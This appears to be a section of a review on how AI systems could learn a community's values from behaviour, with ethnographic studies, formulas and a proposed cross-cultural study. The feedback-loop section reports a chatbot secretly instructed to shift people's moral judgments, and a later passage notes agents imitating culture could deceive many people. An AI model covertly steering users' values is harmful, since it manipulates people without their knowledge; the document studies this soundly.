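### Values, norms, ability and circumstance

A man brings no fish to a village feast. He may not care about his neighbours, or he may be bad at fishing, have lost his net, or come from a family that by custom brings bread. A learner that inferred values from behaviour alone would conclude in every case that he doesn't care about his neighbours.

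It can do better if it sees one thing change at a time. Suppose a woman's choices follow the softmax formula, so that

log odds of giving = w × neighbour's gain + n × (1 if others are watching, otherwise 0) − c

where w is how much she cares about the neighbour, n is the pressure of the norm, and c is how hard giving is for her at the time. When she is alone and the neighbour would gain 2, she gives half the time. The log odds are then 0, which fits w = 0.5 with c = 1, but also w = 2 with c = 4. If she gives 73% of the time when others are watching, n must be 1. If she also gives 73% of the time when she is alone and the neighbour would gain 4, then w must be 0.5 and c must be 1. After a bad harvest, she gives only 27% of the time when alone, with the gain back at 2. The learner can now explain this by a rise in c from 1 to 2, without concluding that she has stopped caring.

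Even this learner would go wrong if it misunderstood what kind of exchange it was watching. *The influence of cultural framing on play in the trust game* (Cronk, 2007) reports an experiment with 100 Maasai men in Kenya. Cronk gave each man 100 shillings, about a day's wage, and paired the men anonymously. The first player could give some of his money to the second. Cronk tripled the gift, and the second player could then return as much as he liked. For half the pairs, Cronk added one sentence to the instructions: "This is an osotua game."

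Osotua, which means "umbilical cord", is a lasting bond between people who ask each other only for what they need and give what is needed freely, without keeping accounts. Men who heard an extra sentence mentioning osotua before playing gave less. First players gave 31% of their money instead of 38%, and second players returned 25.5% of theirs instead of 32.5%. First players also expected less back. A learner that measured generosity by the size of gifts would mistakenly conclude that the reminder of osotua had made the men less generous.

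Cronk argues that the men had stopped treating the gift as an investment and started responding to need, so it would be equally wrong to infer that they trusted each other less. In the osotua games, second players returned a larger share to men who had given less, which fits this explanation. The evidence is modest, because there were only 25 pairs in each condition and the drop in first players' gifts, taken alone, could have been chance.

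What people say can mislead a learner too. Cronk reports that Maasai in the same area say they prefer sons but take better care of daughters. He suggests that stating a preference for sons supports their claim to be genuine Maasai, which some others dispute. Men there need wealth to marry, so daughters of poor families are more likely than sons to marry and have children. A learner would have to observe both what people say and what they do, because neither explains the other.

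Some anthropologists doubt that anyone can infer values from behaviour. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) gives an example from Clifford Geertz's account of cockfights in Bali, where men bet large sums at even odds on birds that were clearly outmatched. The men were showing loyalty and saving face, but an observer who thought the bets were about money would infer that they were foolish.

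This objection is strong against a learner that only counts visible acts, but weaker against one that can also ask questions. Before running his games, Cronk interviewed ten men about osotua, and he recommends combining experiments with this kind of research. Children also rely on explanations when watching isn't enough, as the Bandongo adults remembered doing.

### Belonging to several groups

A hierarchical model can represent people who differ from their group's average, but it usually puts each person in a single group. A nurse from a fishing family might share according to need on the ward and according to age and rank at home. A learner that assigned her to only one of these groups would be wrong about how she shares in the other setting, and one that averaged the two would be wrong in both.

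Behavior varies a great deal even within an ethnic group that has a strong tradition of giving. In a study of Maasai in Kenya, Archambault, Kalenscher and De Laat (2019) found that sharing depended on how close the other person was, what there was to share, and the combination of the two. A single number for Maasai generosity would therefore predict little. Lightner and Hagen (2021), in *Acculturation and market integration are associated with greater trust*, found that trust among Tanzanian Maasai varied with how far people had adopted the ways of the wider society and how involved they were in markets. A learner needs to know which of a person's groups matters in a given situation and how strongly the person belongs to it.

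### Concepts that carry from one task to another

A learner that knows only how a village shares fish would not know how the village would share a water pump. People seem to handle new situations by recognising a familiar kind of relationship in them. When researchers had Orma villagers in Kenya play a public goods game, in which players contribute to a common pot, the villagers spontaneously called it *harambee*, their word for community fundraising.

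Values from daily life can affect how people play an unfamiliar game. Gerkey (2022), in *Cooperation in Context*, found that people in Kamchatka, in Russia's far east, cooperated far more in a public goods game than people elsewhere. He attributes this to the importance of cooperation in their lives, since collectives organise fishing and herding there. When he described the game in terms of those collectives, people's contributions related differently to what they expected of others.

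The useful concepts are therefore likely to be kinds of relationship, such as a loan, a duty to family or a common fund. Features like "other agent has onion" don't capture these relationships, because the other chef may have received a gift, be owed one, or have just taken what was hers.

### Choosing whom to learn from

In an experiment reported in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026), people tried to find rewarding routes through a network. Later players could each choose one of five earlier players to learn from, and 86.7% chose the highest scorer.

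Copying the most successful players is a sensible way to learn a skill, but it could work very badly for learning generosity. Sharing took time in the kitchen game, so the top scorers would tend to be people who gave little away. A learner that copied them would become selfish, even in a generous community.

Learning equally from everyone would give bullies and visitors as much influence as the people others admire. Weighting people by attachment, as the 2017 model does, still requires designers to choose the first attachments. Designers could instead ask members of the community whom they would want a child to learn from. Their answers might favour respected older men, so the learner would also need to learn from the people those men overrule.

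### A rule for adoption

Without a rule for which inferred values to adopt, a learner might know a community's values without holding them, like Kelly's scholar of Sparta. If it instead adopted every value it inferred, its values would change depending on whom it observed, and it would adopt any value it inferred by mistake.

One simple rule would let an inferred value in gradually:

new weight = old weight + r × confidence × (inferred weight − old weight)

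Here r is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how fast the learner changes. Suppose r is 0.5, the learner gives strangers a weight of 0.1, and it infers that the community gives them 0.5. If it is 90% confident in that inference, its own weight rises to 0.28, and if it is 20% confident, its weight rises to 0.14. The learner keeps its estimate of other people's values separate from its own values, so designers can compare the two and reverse a bad change.

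This rule protects the learner against weak evidence, but the learner can still acquire bad values. If it were sure that its neighbours despised strangers, it would learn to despise strangers too.

### Following change

A culture's values change, so a learner has to give old evidence less weight. If evidence loses a fifth of its weight every year, an observation from ten years ago counts for about a tenth as much as one from today. A learner that forgot faster would keep up with changes better, but it might forget how people behaved in the last famine, which could be its only evidence of what they do when food runs out.

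Smart and colleagues found that 53% of the papers they reviewed treated values as fixed. The figure is rough because pairs of reviewers agreed on this question only about half the time.

### When people learn from the models that learn from them

An AI system that talks to millions of people could change the values it is trying to learn, whereas a child has little influence on her village's values. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe a loop in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to other people, and then learn from those people again. They warn that this could lead to lock-in, where one set of beliefs or values becomes dominant and the alternatives fade.

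In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person has some evidence of her own. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, which people treat as independent evidence although it partly consists of what they told it. They therefore count their own evidence twice, and the AI learns from their inflated confidence. On each trip round the loop, this borrowed confidence is multiplied by

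(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

where λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI. A trust of 1 means taking the other's belief as seriously as one's own. With 100 people and both trusts at 0.11, the product is 1.21, so after ten trips the original confidence has grown almost sevenfold. New evidence arrives at a steady rate and can't keep up, so early errors become permanent. If the product is below 1, the echo dies away and people eventually find the right answer.

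Qiu and colleagues add that people may trust a source less when it pools the views of a very large group, so a large population doesn't guarantee lock-in. They doubt that giving each user a personal model would help, because each user could end up in a small echo chamber. By their formula, though, one person with one personal AI would lock in only if λ₁ × λ₂ were above 1, which takes far more trust. Unlike the quantity in this model, values may have no correct answer, so the danger is that opinions that were popular by chance at the start crowd out the rest.

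The researchers also simulated 100 people with a language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, and gave them opinions from an online debating forum. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which summarised what they all thought. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. This is weak evidence about real people, because the same model generated all the simulated people and they had instructions about how much to trust the authority.

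Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models, measuring the variety of ideas in users' messages about morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures showed a loss of variety, but only two of the losses were statistically significant. New versions differ from old ones in many ways besides having learned from more recent users, so the loop may not have caused the downturns. The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

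There is better evidence that models can influence people's values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed them with a chatbot secretly instructed to make harsh judges more lenient and lenient judges harsher. On average, lenient ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and were at 4.7 two weeks later. Harsh ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and then to 7.0. The researchers report that further analyses ruled out the tendency of extreme ratings to drift towards the middle as an explanation. Conversations with a neutral chatbot on unrelated topics did not change people's ratings.

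*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports a similar effect. People who talked to a model built to follow moral rules leaned more towards following rules afterwards, and those who talked to one built to seek the best overall outcome leaned more towards seeking the best outcome. Both shifts were about 0.7 standard deviations or slightly more.

AI assistants may shift people's values even without instructions to do so. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 Americans to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the problem with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything, while others read a fixed text written by AI. Those who talked to an assistant then put more weight on personal interests relative to social ones, by about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. The shift had largely faded by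 the next task, and people's values didn't measurably become more alike. Nobody knows whether daily conversations would have a lasting effect.

AI can have a lasting effect on what people do. In the network experiment, the best route required three early losses, which people tend to avoid. Brinkmann and colleagues put three machine players that had discovered this route into only the first generation of 15 groups. In nine of the groups, some people in each of the four later generations still used it. In 15 groups without machines, only one person found it. But the route spread because people could see that it earned more points, and a value such as modesty has no score that people can compare.

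Researchers who study the loop only by comparing texts could easily mistake a shared style for shared values. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) found that contestants' code became more alike in wording as AI tools spread, but found no sign that their approaches to the problems did.

Removing AI-written text from a model's training data would not break the loop because, as *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out, models may have influenced people's behaviour before anyone records it as human data. Designers do control parts of the loop. For language, *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) identifies two: whether everyone shares one model, and whether the model keeps learning from its users. A learner could also track which people it has advised and give their later behaviour less weight. To measure its influence, it would need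 to compare the people it has advised with similar people it hasn't.

### How existing systems compare

No existing system meets all six requirements.

| System | Separates values from other causes | Variation and several groups | Concepts carry across tasks | Chooses whom to learn from | Adoption rule | Follows change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral learner (Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues) | No | Variation, but one group each | Yes, if told what benefits people | Yes, by attachment | Yes | Yes, over simulated generations |
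| Norm learner (Oldenburg and Tan) | Norms from desires only | No | Not tested | No | Built-in wish to comply | Not tested |
| Expert-following agent (Bhoopchand and colleagues) | No | No | New routes, same game | No, follows bad experts too | None | Learns each new route |
| Punishing agents (Vinitsky and colleagues) | No | No | No | No | Built-in, for punishing only | No, learning has to stop |
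| Approval learner (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner) | No | No | New layouts, same task | No, one caregiver | Yes, from approval | No |
| Cooking-game agents (Oliveira and colleagues) | No | One average per group | Matched by hand | No | Built in | No, trained once |
| Value-system learners (Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues) | No | Variation, but one cluster each | Designed for it, not tested | No | Built in | No |
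| Current language models | Unclear | Many groups, but individuals flattened | Probably | No, developers choose | Unclear | Lags by years |

The systems have different strengths, so combining them is an obvious next step. For example, a hierarchical model could estimate norms and desires together for each group a person belongs to. But this would need much more data, because the learner would have more possible explanations for the same behaviour.

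### Would a faithful learner absorb prejudice?

A learner that met every requirement could still learn bigotry if the people it observed were bigoted. Oliveira and colleagues note that children pick up racial biases by watching adults, and suggest filters to block anything discriminatory, illegal or contrary to the society's principles.

Critics can answer that choosing a filter itself requires values. In the 2017 model, a high weight on one's own group can represent loyalty or prejudice. Whoever chooses the filter has to decide where loyalty becomes prejudice, and communities disagree about that. The law doesn't settle the matter, because some laws are discriminatory.

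Filters can also go wrong. In 2024, Google tried to correct its Gemini image generator's tendency to default to white men by secretly adding instructions to diversify the people in its pictures. According to Schmer-Galunder, the results included racially diverse Nazi soldiers and female popes. The filter's aim was reasonable, but it ignored context, which a culturally aware learner is supposed to understand.

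Critics are right that a filter on learned values isn't neutral, but that is no reason to leave it out. Parents have to use their own values to correct what their children pick up. A short, public list of prohibitions also requires much less agreement than a complete moral code. Still, adding a filter means accepting that some values should come from outside the community's behaviour.

### A universal code, local values or both

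Supporters of a universal code can argue that it protects people whom local values treat badly, such as a widow whose neighbours think she shouldn't own land. People can read and dispute the code, and a traveller knows what to expect from a machine anywhere. The code could also build on some existing agreement. Children and adults in five societies thought people should forgive accidents, and Smart and colleagues describe the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory that every culture has a fixed set of basic values in common. But people who agree that both loyalty and honesty matter may still disagree about whether to report a brother for theft.

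The case for local learning is that the same act can be polite in one place and insulting in another, and no small group of designers could know all these differences. Schmer-Galunder also warns against monoculture, citing German foresters who planted timber trees in neat rows and cleared away everything else. Timber production rose at first, but the soil and eventually the forest suffered. The analogy is not evidence about AI, but the loss of alternative values would be similarly hard to reverse.

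Local learning has risks besides prejudice. The values an agent learns from a community may be those of its most powerful members. Oliveira and colleagues add that someone could use an agent that imitates people's culture to win their trust and deceive many of them at once.

Mixed proposals are meant to keep the advantages of both. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues for many AI systems, each following norms that people have agreed on for that system. An AI tutor in a school and an AI scheduler in a hospital could then follow different rules, even in the same town. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) starts from the view that the right decision is one the people affected would agree to. Since machines can't negotiate with everyone about everything, it proposes approximations of that agreement that take less time and computation. The aim is to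 prevent one party from imposing its view on the others.

For an agent that works among people, combining learned values with fixed protections seems the most defensible choice. The agent could learn from its neighbours how much to give and when an offer of help would embarrass someone, while the fixed protections would cover people the neighbours might mistreat. Someone would still have to decide what the agent should learn and what should be fixed, though observing how people live and what they object to can inform that decision.

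### A decisive study

No existing study shows that an agent can learn a value from one kind of behaviour and use it to predict another kind in real people. A study in eight societies could test this. Some of the societies should be neighbours, as the BaYaka and Bandongo are, so that differences in climate and markets don't explain all the differences in behaviour.

In the first task, people would do paid work, such as sorting seeds, and could give up some of their pay by stopping to help a partner. Researchers would vary how much the partner gained, whether the partner was a relative or a stranger, and whether anyone else would find out. They would also measure how fast each person worked alone, to separate ability from generosity. The agent would learn from people's choices about whether to help.

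In the second, quite different task, people from the same societies whom the agent had never observed would divide a week's supply of cooking fuel between their own household and another. Half would get neutral instructions, and half would hear the task described in terms of a local custom of giving. Before anyone played, local people who weren't taking part would judge which choices in each task counted as generous, so researchers wouldn't have to match onions to money themselves.

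The agent would compete with two simpler methods:

- A copying baseline, trained on the same recordings, would expect people to give in the second task as often as people in their society gave in the most similar moments of the first.
- A demographic baseline would use only age, gender, schooling, income and household size.

All three would also see a few second-task choices from two further societies, to learn roughly how much people give in it. Researchers would publish every prediction before the second task began, then calculate the agent's advantage over each baseline:

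advantage = average of log(P_agent / P_baseline)

Each P is the probability a method gave to the choice a person made. If the agent gave a choice a probability of 0.7 and the baseline gave it 0.6, that choice would add log(0.7 / 0.6), or about 0.15, to the total before averaging.

The number of societies matters more than the number of people, because people in the same society aren't independent tests of whether the method works across cultures. If the agent were no better than a baseline, with an independent 50% chance of beating it in each society, it would do so in at least seven of the eight only about 3.5% of the time.

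If copying people's behavior worked as well as inferring their rewards, the inference would have added nothing. If the demographic baseline did equally well, the apparent cultural differences might come from who took part, as some of the difference in the cooking game probably did. An agent that succeeded with neutral instructions but failed when people heard about a local custom would have learned how much people give, but not what giving means to them.

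If the learner failed to beat either baseline, the result would be harder to interpret, because people's generosity might not carry over from one task to the other. To check, researchers would ask a separate group in each society to do both tasks. If their choices in the first did not predict their choices in the second, no learner could have succeeded by generalizing from one to the other.

Prediction alone wouldn't show that an agent had adopted a society's values. To test for that, researchers could give each society's agent its own supply of fuel, reward it for keeping the fuel, and see how much it gave away when nobody was checking. Local people could judge the agent's decisions without knowing whether a person or a machine had made them.

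The same communities could also help test the feedback loop. For two years, a randomly chosen half of them would use an assistant that kept learning from them, and the other half would use one that had stopped learning at the start. If the loop narrows people's values, people's choices should become more alike in the first group of communities than in the second.
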